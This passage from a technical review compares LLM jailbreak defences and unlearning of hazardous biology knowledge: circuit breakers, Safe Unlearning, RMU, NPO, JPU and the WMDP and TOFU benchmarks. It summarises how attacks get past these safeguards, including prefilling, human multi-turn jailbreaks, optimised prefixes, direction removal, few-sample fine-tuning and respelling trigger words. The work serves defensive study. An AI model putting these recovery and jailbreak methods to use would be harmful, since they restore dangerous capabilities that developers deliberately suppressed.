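| DPO, large β | 0% | 24.1% | 34% | 48% | 12% | 8.8% |
| DPO, small β | 0% | 0.2% | 2% | 14% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 4% | 15% | 0% | 29.6% |

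Safe Unlearning defended against jailbreaks far better than supervised training on refusals, which had little effect. But DPO with a small β did just as well as Safe Unlearning. The effect seems to depend on how strongly training pushes the model away from the harmful answer, whether or not developers call the method unlearning. Zhang and colleagues accept this and count DPO with a small β as an unlearning method.

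The two strongest defences also made Llama refuse about a third of the harmless requests. On Mistral-7B, the other main model in the study, Safe Unlearning wrongly refused 7.2 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for DPO with a small β. PAIR succeeded about a quarter of the time against both.

The researchers also measured how likely the models found harmful answers that another model had written. They used perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

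perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | earlier text) )

A perplexity of 2 means that the model gives tokens a geometric mean probability of one half. For the unseen requests, perplexity was 1.7 without a defence, 1.7 with supervised refusals, 2.2 with the large-β version of DPO and about 590,000 with Safe Unlearning. Refusal training left the body of the harmful answers almost as predictable as before. Safe Unlearning made them very improbable throughout, which would explain why prefilling no longer worked.

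Some harmful content was harder to suppress because it varies more. Instructions for a pipe bomb always involve similar steps, but a persuasive article that denies a genocide can be written in many different ways. The method also worked less well on biased or hateful content and on requests whose harm depends on context.

### Circuit breakers: disrupting the internal states

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues proposed in June 2024, act on a model's hidden states instead of the probabilities of its answers. The idea is that a model must pass through certain hidden states to write harmful text, whatever the prompt. Training makes the model enter different, useless states instead.

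For a harmful text, let h be the original model's hidden state and h′ the edited model's. For an ordinary text, let g and g′ be the corresponding states. Training minimises

L = c_s × max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c_r × ‖g − g′‖

Here cos is the cosine similarity, and c_s and c_r set the balance between disrupting harmful text and preserving ordinary text. At the start of training c_r is zero, and by the end the two are equal. Because of the max, the term for harmful text can't fall any further once h′ is at right angles to h. For example, if the state had two numbers, training could turn (3, 4) into (4, −3), which is at right angles to it because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0.

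Most of the harmful texts used to train the circuit breaker are answers without the requests that led to them, so it should be triggered by what the model is writing, even after a jailbreak has got past the model's refusals. The answer then often turns into nonsense.

The table shows the attack success rates that Zou and colleagues measured on HarmBench. Cygnet is a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling hidden states.

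| Attack | Refusal-trained Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Optimised input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

The model's score for conversation quality fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues also got good results with circuit breakers, which on Llama-3.1 were about as effective as Safe Unlearning but wrongly refused only 5.2 percent of the harmless requests.

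### Human testers and adaptive attacks

These results did not hold up against stronger attacks. In July, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100 percent success rate with an improved version of the embedding attack. This attack bypasses the vocabulary and adjusts the numbers that enter the model, much like learning an artificial word for an image model. It requires access to the weights, and Zou and colleagues had already called it unrealistically strong. Schwinn agrees that the result may not carry over to ordinary prompts but takes it as a sign that the original claims were too optimistic.

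The following month, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that experienced testers they had hired could jailbreak four defended models through chat alone. The models had no extra filters. Up to three testers tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, each spending up to 30 minutes. They succeeded against Cygnet 70.4 percent of the time, and a successful attack took 16.5 minutes on average. Across the four models, about 92 percent of successful attacks needed more than one message.

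The human testers succeeded more often against Cygnet than against the version with circuit breakers alone, although Cygnet had looked safer in the automated tests, so automated tests can rank defences wrongly. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated success rates too closely because the testers could send many messages and the automated attacks only one, but real users can also send many.

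Automated attacks have since improved too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They chose the kind of attack most likely to beat each defence and set no tight limit on computing power. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. To attack circuit breakers, they trained a language model to write attack prompts, and it succeeded on every HarmBench request.

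The study deliberately disregards how much effort an attack takes, so it doesn't show how much harder circuit breakers make one. They may still stop many casual attempts. But the failures are hard to reconcile with the original aim of removing the model's ability to produce harmful output, since prompts alone recovered that ability.

### JPU: training against attacks as they change

Nasr and colleagues argue from older work on image classifiers that training against a fixed set of attacks fails once the attacker tries something new. The classifiers became meaningfully robust only when training included a search for new attacks, as adversarial erasure does for image models.

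Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU) applies this approach to language models. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, first examined a model that had gone through an earlier unlearning method. They found that successful jailbreaks mostly activated parameters in the middle layers that the unlearning had not changed. JPU therefore repeats three steps:

1. It finds prompts that the current model fails to refuse, and creates variations of them.
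2. It traces which connections inside the model contribute most to a compliant opening, and selects those that matter little for ordinary text.
3. It trains the selected connections, about 5 percent of the total, to produce a refusal and to bring the hidden states closer to those of safe answers. A further loss preserves ordinary abilities.

Wang and colleagues tested JPU against attacks that included a set of 70,000 jailbreak prompts from six methods. The table gives the success rates on that set.

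| Defence | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.15% | 16.43% |
| Repeated refusal training on attack prompts | 15.20% | 15.10% |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.45% | 15.65% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.15% | 14.80% |
| JPU | 4.44% | 12.20% |

JPU cut the success rate by almost four fifths on the older model but by only a quarter on the newer one. It also halved wrongful refusals on Llama 3, from 3.2 to 1.6 percent. Safe Unlearning made almost no difference on Llama 3, despite its excellent results in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The two sets of tests used different attacks and starting models, so neither establishes how well Safe Unlearning works in general.

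JPU trains the model to refuse, using harder prompts and a careful choice of weights. Despite its name, it contains no loss that removes knowledge. Its search covers only attacks on the prompt, a limit that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest adding attacks that change the model's parameters.

### Exclusive Unlearning: keeping one subject

A list of harmful answers will always be incomplete. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, avoid the need for one by listing what the model should keep, such as medicine, and training it to forget everything else. The method has the model generate varied text of its own, then makes its predictions for such text as uninformative as possible. The forgetting loss is the average log-probability of that text:

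L_forget = E[log p_θ(x)] = KL(p_θ ‖ p_u) − T log V

In this formula, p_u is a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely, and KL measures how far the model's predictions are from it. T is the length of the text and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a confident prediction of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent gives a loss of −0.17 for one token, while four equal probabilities give −1.39, the lowest possible value. Ordinary fine-tuning on medical instructions runs at the same time to protect the chosen subject.

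The table shows how often one set of jailbreaks succeeded against four small models. Fine-tuning on medical data makes most of the models easier to jailbreak. The middle three columns show this effect and how much adding DPO or gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples helps.

| Model | Original | Medical data only | With DPO | With gradient ascent | Exclusive Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
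| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 48.6% | 6.7% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1% | 60.3% | 3.5% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 14.2% | 39.2% | 20.8% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 29.2% | 45.9% | 28.6% | 42.1% | 0.3% |

Gradient ascent stopped nearly all the plain harmful requests but did worse than DPO against jailbreaks on every model. Sasaki and colleagues found that a jailbreak moves the model's hidden state away from the region of harmful requests and towards the region of ordinary ones. Gradient ascent had disrupted only the region of harmful requests, while Exclusive Unlearning had disrupted both.

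Part of the protection comes from a separate check that returns a fixed refusal when the model's predictions are close to uniform, instead of the gibberish the model would otherwise produce. Sasaki and colleagues gave the gradient-ascent models the same check, so the check doesn't explain the difference between the two.

The method removes most of the model's general usefulness. Average scores on medical multiple-choice questions changed by at most about three percentage points, but OLMo-2-7B's score on school mathematics fell from 71 percent to less than 1 percent. The resulting model could be acceptable as a medical assistant but would be useless as a general chatbot.

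Further fine-tuning weakened even this defence. After the model was trained on 400 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, attacks succeeded about 40 percent of the time. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the harmful abilities were suppressed but not fully erased, and they recommend the method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards.

### Lost knowledge or a stronger refusal

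The way Safe Unlearning generalises suggests that it doesn't remove knowledge, although it is the strongest candidate for doing so because it makes harmful answers very improbable from beginning to end. Zhang and colleagues describe a "ripple effect", in which a model trained against answers about theft also stops explaining how to make a bomb. Training on answers about theft can't single out facts about explosives for deletion, because those answers don't contain any. It more likely acts on something that harmful answers have in common.

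They give a similar explanation, that the model's hidden states for harmful answers form a cluster separate from those for harmless ones, so suppressing part of the cluster affects the rest. They also point to steps that many crimes share, such as using a false identity. Losing those steps would be closer to losing knowledge.

The probabilities of individual words are also evidence against removal. In an answer to a request about sabotaging a laboratory, the probability of a stock opening like "Here are some ways" fell from 0.23 to less than one in ten billion. In an answer about business etiquette in Japan, a similar opening stayed at 0.93. The model can clearly still produce the phrase and has learned when to avoid it. Related facts also remained. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions that drew on knowledge close to the unlearned material. Developers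 want the model to keep this knowledge, but it includes many of the pieces of a harmful answer.

Safe Unlearning fits what Yoon and colleagues call suppression, and it also trains the model to refuse. Yoon and colleagues note that one system may combine the two. When Zhang and colleagues left out the loss that trains refusals, the models answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition.

"Stronger refusal" therefore describes JPU fairly, but it is too narrow for the other methods. Safe Unlearning and circuit breakers can interrupt an answer after it has begun, which ordinary refusal training does poorly. Exclusive Unlearning disrupts nearly everything outside one subject. All of these methods still look much more like suppression than removal.

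Attack success rates can't show whether unlearning has removed dangerous knowledge from a model, because benchmarks like HarmBench mainly measure whether the model complies, and a model can retain knowledge without using it in its answers. A better test would be to fine-tune the defended model on harmless text and then check whether it answers dangerous questions more accurately than a model that never learned the material.

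## Unlearning and refusal training compared on hazardous biology knowledge

Asking a model test questions is a more direct way to find out what it still knows. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich and Princeton tested three protected versions of the language model Zephyr-7B on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Two had gone through unlearning and the third through refusal training. All three scored little better than guessing, and the researchers then tried to recover the correct answers.

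### The WMDP questions

The exam was part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. The first version had 4,157 questions. The released set has 3,668, including 1,273 in the biology part, WMDP-Bio, according to the paper *Exploration Hacking* (2026).

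A public list of the most dangerous facts in biology would help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about closely related knowledge, such as precursors and components of the knowledge they wanted models to lose. They also removed 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish and used them as a private test. Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B scored similarly on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is fairly good evidence that the public questions can stand in for the more dangerous ones.

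Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

Zephyr-7B's score of 64.4 percent on biology would then mean that it knows about 53 percent of the answers, and a score of 30 percent would mean that a model knows about 7 percent. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

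To see what else a model has lost, researchers usually add MMLU, a general exam with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

Li and colleagues focused on hosted models, where attackers can only send prompts or use a company's fine-tuning service. They argued for unlearning because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. They also suggested that a company could keep the original model for approved users, such as virologists, and give everyone else the unlearned one.

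### RMU: noise in place of hidden states

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) grew out of the WMDP project. Like circuit breakers, it changes the model's hidden states. It minimises

L = E_F ‖M_θ(t) − c × u‖² + α × E_R ‖M_θ(t) − M_ref(t)‖²

The symbols mean the following:

- M_θ(t) is the hidden state that the edited model produces for token t at one chosen layer, and M_ref(t) is the original model's hidden state there.
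- u is a random vector that stays fixed during training, and c sets its size.
- E_F is the average over tokens in the forget set, and E_R is the average over tokens in the retain set.
- α sets how much weight the retain set gets.

For biology, the forget set is research papers on the subjects of the exam questions, and the retain set is Wikipedia text. Training uses none of the questions themselves.

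Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the target, c × u, is (6, 8). If a token in a paper on viruses has the hidden state (1, 2), its squared distance from the target is 25 + 36 = 61, and training moves it closer. Training also moves another token from the same paper, at (3, −1), towards (6, 8). This shrinks the difference between the two tokens, which later layers need to distinguish one pathogen from another. The target for a token from Wikipedia is its own original state, so it should not move.

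(Li and colleagues' first version, which they called CUT, took its direction from the difference between prompts about a "novice" and an "expert" in the subject. RMU uses a random direction instead.)

Łucki and colleagues examined the noise in a question about virulence factors. From the token "vir" onwards, all the hidden states at the last edited layer pointed in nearly the same direction, including those of harmless words. Harmless questions can also trigger the noise. When they asked the model how to protect themselves from bacteria, it started with sensible advice on washing hands but soon produced gibberish.

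### NPO: a push that weakens

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) works on the probabilities of answers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Negative Preference Optimization* as a more stable replacement for gradient ascent. Apart from a constant factor, its loss is the one that Safe Unlearning applies to harmful answers. The gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

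W = 2 P_θ^β / (P_θ^β + P_ref^β)

Here P_θ is the unwanted answer's probability in the edited model and P_ref is its probability in the original. W starts at 1 and, with β at 1, falls to about 0.02 when the answer's probability drops to 1 percent of its original value. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps, while with NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number.

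How much this helps depends on β. Łucki and colleagues chose 0.05 after trying several values. At that setting, an answer whose probability has fallen to 1 percent of its original value still has a weight of about 0.89, so their version of NPO behaves much like gradient ascent until an answer becomes extremely improbable. The model collapsed in their first attempts, which they prevented by adding a loss that trains it to keep answering harmless questions correctly.

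### Three versions of Zephyr-7B

Łucki and colleagues used an RMU model published by WMDP's creators and trained the other two versions themselves. They used GPT-4o mini to generate thousands of multiple-choice questions from the WMDP papers. For the refusal baseline, they used DPO with one of 80 stock refusals as the preferred answer and the correct option as the rejected one. NPO training lowered the probability of the correct option without a preferred answer to replace it.

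This baseline is narrower than the refusal training of a commercial chat model because it covers only the hazardous subjects. The training data also differed between methods: NPO and DPO used questions in the same format as the test, while RMU used only ordinary scientific text. The comparison is therefore between three complete training setups, which differ in more than their loss functions.

Łucki and colleagues left out embedding-corrupted prompts, although it had the best published results on WMDP. This method uses a separate classifier to detect forbidden subjects and then scrambles the input to an unchanged model. They consider it a filter, since all the knowledge stays in the model's weights.

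They assumed full access to the weights and, for most tests, to the original Zephyr-7B as well. They acknowledge that this is much more access than RMU was designed to withstand. But they wanted to know whether the knowledge was still in the model, and someone who downloads an open model has this access. By their standard, unlearning fails if even one method recovers much of the accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training them on data that contains little information about the subject.

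### Five ways to recover the answers

| Test | What the researchers did | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Converted the hidden state at each layer straight into scores for A, B, C and D | Reading the activations |
| Fine-tuning | Trained the model briefly on 5 to 1,000 samples | Changing the weights |
| Direction removal | Found the average difference between the original and protected models' hidden states, then removed that direction at every layer | Changing the activations |
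| Optimised prefix | Searched for text that, placed before a question, brings the hidden states close to the original model's | The weights during the search, then only prompts |
| Pruning | Deleted weights that matter for the hazardous questions but not for MMLU | Changing the weights |

In every test, the model's scored answer was the option with the highest probability, even if the model would have written a refusal. A version that had only learned to refuse would therefore not score higher if it became more willing to answer.

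The optimised prefix needed the most work. Li and colleagues had reported that GCG, the standard search for adversarial text, failed against their method, RMU, after more than seven hours, but they tried it on only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. GCG looks for text that makes the model begin its answer in a chosen way. Łucki and colleagues found that this can't work against RMU, because the model produced gibberish even when they wrote the start of a correct answer for it. Their enhanced version places the text before the question and is meant to keep the gibberish from starting. They ran the search on six questions and then used the same prefix for the whole exam, so it can't have contained the answers.

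The table below gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio in percent. The figures in brackets are the share of the lost accuracy that each test recovered:

share recovered = (accuracy after the test − accuracy before) / (original accuracy − accuracy before)

For RMU, fine-tuning recovered (62.4 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9), or 94 percent, of the lost accuracy. Correcting for guessing would not change these shares.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO refusals |
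|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |
| Direction removal | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
| Optimised prefix | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) |
| Pruning | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |

On MMLU, where the original model scored 58.1 percent, the same models did as follows:

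| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples | 58.0 | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Direction removal | 57.3 | 45.6 | 46.7 |
| Pruning | 56.5 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

RMU did the least damage to general knowledge and was the easiest to undo. Removing one direction per layer fully restored the biology score without changing any weights. For NPO and DPO, the same operation also lowered the MMLU score, so it may have damaged some of the knowledge it was meant to uncover.

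An attacker doesn't need the original model for this. Łucki and colleagues also estimated the directions from the protected model alone, by comparing its hidden states on hazardous questions with those on harmless text. With these directions, the best scores were 55 percent for RMU, 49 percent for NPO and 56 percent for DPO.

The logit lens, by contrast, recovered almost nothing from the RMU model, because RMU scrambles the hidden states in the early layers and leaves little in later ones that a simple readout can use. Direction removal shows that the information was still there, so a readout that finds nothing is weak evidence of removal. Li and colleagues had taken a similar result as a sign that their method, RMU, did more than hide the knowledge.

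Five samples from the forget set might teach the model a little hazardous biology, but hardly enough to answer hundreds of questions. The team also fine-tuned on ten samples from the retain set, which covers general biology and doesn't overlap with the hazardous material. Accuracy rose to 61.6 percent for RMU, 52.7 percent for NPO and 57.0 percent for DPO. NPO had recovered the least knowledge after five hazardous samples, but it recovered more after ten harmless ones. With 1,000 harmless samples, all three versions recovered the knowledge completely.

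### Does unlearning differ from refusal training?

Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training. Their results strongly support this if it means that both leave most of the knowledge accessible to anyone who has the weights. The conclusion goes too far if it means that both protections are equally hard to undo. Of the two unlearning methods, RMU was easier to undo than DPO, the refusal baseline, in every test except the logit lens, while NPO was harder to undo in all five. The researchers themselves write that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning".

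The label "unlearning" therefore does not reliably indicate how durable a safeguard is. A developer who replaced refusal training with RMU, expecting it to be more durable, would have made the hazardous knowledge easier to restore.

The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. Each method is represented by only one trained model. With 1,273 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gap between 46.0 and 49.0 for the optimised prefix could easily be due to chance. The team also studied RMU more closely than the other two methods and adapted the prefix search to RMU's noise, which may have made RMU look worse than the others.

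The results also depend on how the questions are formatted. Łucki and colleagues repeated the tests with the markers that Zephyr-7B expects around a user's message. Fine-tuning on five samples then recovered 90 percent of the lost accuracy for RMU, 49 percent for NPO and 92 percent for DPO. The optimised prefix recovered 62, 55 and 53 percent, respectively, so NPO no longer outperformed refusal training in that test. On the cybersecurity questions, fine-tuning recovered 94, 74 and 71 percent, but the protected models had lost much less accuracy there, so these percentages are less reliable.

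*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, due February 2027), a benchmark of twelve methods, also found that robustness depended on the attack. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO and its relatives generally resisted optimised prefixes and retraining on hazardous text better than RMU did. After fine-tuning on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics, RMU held up better than NPO on the multiple-choice questions. This partly conflicts with the results on Zephyr-7B, where fine-tuning on ten samples of harmless biology restored almost all the knowledge RMU had suppressed.

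Fan and colleagues also quantized the NPO and RMU models, which means storing them at lower precision. Quantization had brought back forgotten text in other experiments, but here the scores on WMDP stayed near 25 percent. The failure of one recovery method is not enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

### Attacks through prompts alone

Most users of a hosted model can't fine-tune it or access its activations, and RMU does much better under those conditions. Łucki and colleagues tried paraphrasing the questions, translating them into less common languages and adding malicious examples, without much success. Prefilling the start of the answer, which works well against refusal training, didn't help either, because a model whose hidden states have turned to noise can't usefully continue the answer.

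Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested prompts more systematically in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They tested models from eight unlearning methods with questions that they had turned into poems or conversations, stripped of the original technical terms by substituting others, or placed after irrelevant text. Scores hardly changed for RMU or for representation rerouting, the training method behind circuit breakers. Four other methods also resisted the prompts, but those models had lost general ability as well, which may explain part of their resistance.

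The exception was Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains a model to write about a subject as a novice would, so the text stays fluent. The ELM model scored around 30 percent on WMDP-Bio, but 57.3 percent when filler text in Hindi came before the question. The original Zephyr-7B scored 66.5 percent. Jang and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read the answers from the models' hidden states. The classifiers found nothing useful in the RMU model, but the Hindi text made the ELM model's answers readable again. Perhaps the unfamiliar opening disrupts the patterns that the ELM model learned to respond to.

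Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) report newer tests in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, which first appeared in August 2026. They ran the optimised prefix attack and two attacks that need only prompts: Crescendo, which leads up to the question over several messages, and Dialogue Injection, which adds invented earlier messages in which the model promises to comply. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, using the more successful of the two prompt-only attacks in each case. The original models scored 65.9 percent (Zephyr-7B) and 69.1 percent (Llama-3-8B). SimNPO is a variant of NPO that needs no reference model, and OrthoGrad adjusts each forgetting step so that it interferes less with the retain set.

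| Method | Zephyr-7B: no attack | Prompts only | Optimised prefix | Llama-3-8B: no attack | Prompts only | Optimised prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 31.7% | 30.9% | 36.4% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 28.1% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 49.3% | 33.2% | 25.9% | 49.1% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 27.2% | 51.7% | 29.5% | 25.3% | 54.2% |
| SimNPO | 45.6% | 33.5% | 41.4% | 26.1% | 24.7% | 60.1% |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 29.6% | 47.4% | 27.4% | 24.7% | 62.5% |

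The prompt-only attacks recovered a substantial part of the lost knowledge only from the Zephyr-7B model trained with ELM. Putting a few school and college biology questions and their answers before the test question also raised that model's score, to 55.8 percent, while models trained with the other methods still scored close to chance.

These failed attacks are weaker evidence for unlearning than they seem. Crescendo and Dialogue Injection were designed to persuade a model not to refuse, but most of these models produce noise or pick the wrong multiple-choice answer instead of refusing. The rewordings of Jang and colleagues are a fairer test, and RMU withstood those too.

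Still, altered prompts can get past RMU. Łucki and colleagues wrote a program that changes the spelling of the words that trigger RMU's noise. On the altered questions, the RMU model scored within about two points of the original Zephyr-7B. Random alterations made little difference. The program needs the model's activations to find the right words, but the altered questions can be used without them, and they also raised the score of an RMU version of another model, Mixtral-8x7B. An attacker could therefore prepare such prompts on an open model and try them on a hosted one with similar unlearning.

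The newer results with optimised prefixes contradict the earlier ranking, because RMU now looks like the most robust method instead of the weakest. Diamant and colleagues attacked the same published RMU file as Łucki and colleagues, using code from that earlier study, but recovered only 14 percent of the lost accuracy, while Łucki and colleagues recovered 70 percent. Diamant and colleagues kept a term in their search that favours fluent text, which Łucki and colleagues had dropped, and this may account for some of the difference. The higher figure should be used to judge what remains in the model, because a successful attack proves that the information is there, while an unsuccessful one may just have been badly tuned.

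Training with RMU cut Llama-3-8B's MMLU score from 60 to 40 percent, so it damaged far more than the model's knowledge of pathogens. This broader damage is a likely cause of RMU's excellent result on that model.

None of these prompt-only tests included a model with refusal training. RMU probably protects a hosted model better than refusals alone, because prefilling and rewording easily defeat refusals, but a direct comparison on WMDP is missing.

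### Harmless biology that goes too

The protection also weakens knowledge of subjects close to the unlearned ones, which MMLU hardly measures because few of its questions cover them. Li and colleagues had already noticed that their method preserved scores on college biology but greatly lowered those on introductory virology.

Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe, expert-level questions on subjects closely related to the hazardous ones, such as how pathogens evolved or how laboratories diagnose infections. Zephyr-7B answered 98 percent correctly before unlearning, 47 percent after RMU, and 26 percent after NPO. RMU had lowered its MMLU score by only one point. Language models, not human biologists, checked the questions, but a few faulty questions can't explain a loss this large.

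Unlearning is harder for a company to justify on a general assistant because a medical student who asks about vaccines may get gibberish. With a refusal, the user at least knows what has happened. But Łucki and colleagues' refusal-trained model also had side effects. Its MMLU score fell by more than eight points, the largest loss of the three.

### Whether a recovered score is usable knowledge

Most research on unlearning hazardous knowledge still relies on four-option multiple-choice questions, though answering these is much easier than explaining a procedure, which is what someone planning an attack needs. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) compares its new method with RMU by multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP.

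Fan and colleagues had their models answer the WMDP questions in free text and measured how often the correct answer followed from the response. They scored the responses with another language model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another.

| Model | Free-text answers that contain the correct one |
|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% |
| ELM | 38% |
| DPO refusals | 24% |
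| RMU | 16% |
| NPO | 2% |

RMU and NPO both score close to guessing on the multiple-choice version, but RMU still gives some correct answers in free text. NPO's near-zero result there is less impressive than it looks, because in an example that Fan and colleagues print, its answer is one meaningless string repeated over and over. The NPO model also did much worse than the RMU model at following instructions and solving mathematics problems in writing. The DPO model, which was trained to refuse, stayed close to the original on both. It revealed more of the hazardous knowledge than the RMU and NPO models but kept more of its other abilities.

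Fluency and accuracy can also differ after an attack. Łucki and colleagues easily found prefixes that made the RMU model answer hazardous questions fluently and confidently, but the answers were often wrong. The prefixes that recovered the most accuracy didn't always restore normal conversation. Judging a jailbreak by whether the reply sounds cooperative could therefore overstate or understate how much hazardous knowledge it recovered.

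Direction removal has the same problem. In a small sample from an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only about 40 percent of the answers that became correct after direction removal came with reasoning that supported them, compared with 63 percent for questions the model had answered correctly all along.

A recovery score is therefore best read as a lower bound on the information left in the weights, because a better attack might find more, and probably also as an upper bound on what an attacker could use straight away. The gap between the information left and what is immediately usable matters less to an attacker who can fine-tune the model further than to one who has only a prompt prefix that happens to work.

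These results are also limited by the models tested, almost all of which had 7 or 8 billion parameters and dated from 2023 or 2024. They contained little information that would help a trained biologist, so the experiments can't show how much usable knowledge an attack would recover from a much stronger model.

### Weaker refusals after unlearning

Unlearning can also damage safeguards that a model already has. Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally refuses about 98 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench. A published version that had unlearned hazardous biology with IDK+AP refused none of them, even though IDK+AP trains a model to decline questions on the forget set and answer those on the retain set normally. An RMU version of the same model also refused less often than the original.

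Unlearning probably weakens refusals for the same reason other fine-tuning does. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless samples can weaken refusals, and unlearning is further training on data that rarely includes harmful requests from other subjects. IDK+AP may make the problem worse, because it rewards normal answers to everything outside the forget set.

Some evidence also suggests that unlearning and refusal work through separate mechanisms. In a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with a variant of RMU, removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 98 percent to zero but didn't restore the biology knowledge, so something other than refusal was hiding it. This fits RMU's design and is another reason to distinguish the two kinds of training, even if someone with the weights can undo both.

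Barez and colleagues warned in early 2025 that unlearning could interfere with other safety measures, and that performance losses could add up when developers combine several measures. The evidence on refusals so far covers only a few small models. But neither WMDP nor MMLU contains requests that a model should refuse, so a developer who tests only on these benchmarks could release a model that has unlearned facts about viruses without noticing that it has also become more willing to help with fraud.

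## Filters, prompts and unlearning compared on fictitious authors

The researchers who recovered hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B couldn't check how a copy that had never learned the subject would respond to the same attacks, because they had no such copy. The Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU) lets researchers make one with little compute. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, then fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. Since the authors exist nowhere else, anyone can make the ideal unlearned model by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the pairs about authors it should still know.

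The forget set covers 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors, which means 2, 10 or 20 people and 40, 200 or 400 questions. The other authors form the retain set. Further questions about real writers and general facts show whether unlearning has damaged anything else. (TOFU is a privacy test. It imitates a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget them.)

In a trial run, GPT-4 gave most authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues therefore fixed details such as birthplace, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance. They told GPT-4 to choose a name that matched the birthplace, gender and year of birth, so an author's name is a clue to some of the answers.

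### How Forget Quality works

TOFU's main score starts from the Truth Ratio, which compares wrong answers with the right one:

R = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrased correct answer | question)^(1/length)

The average covers five wrong answers with the same sentence pattern as the correct one. Length is the number of tokens, so the exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token. The formula uses a paraphrase of the correct answer because fine-tuning may make the original wording unusually probable. If tokens have a typical probability of 0.1 in the wrong answers and 0.4 in the paraphrase, R is 0.25. A model that can't distinguish the wrong answers from the paraphrase has an R near 1.

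Forget Quality compares the unlearned model's Truth Ratios with those of the model trained without data on the forgotten authors. For any value r, each model has some share of questions with a ratio below r. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest difference between these two shares at any r. The score is the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

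A high Forget Quality can mean that the models are alike or that the test had too few questions to find a difference. A largest gap of 0.2 gives a Forget Quality of about 0.4 with 40 questions, but less than one in a million with 400 questions. Scores from different splits are therefore not comparable, and a high score on the 1 percent split is rather weak evidence.

### A list of names against fine-tuning

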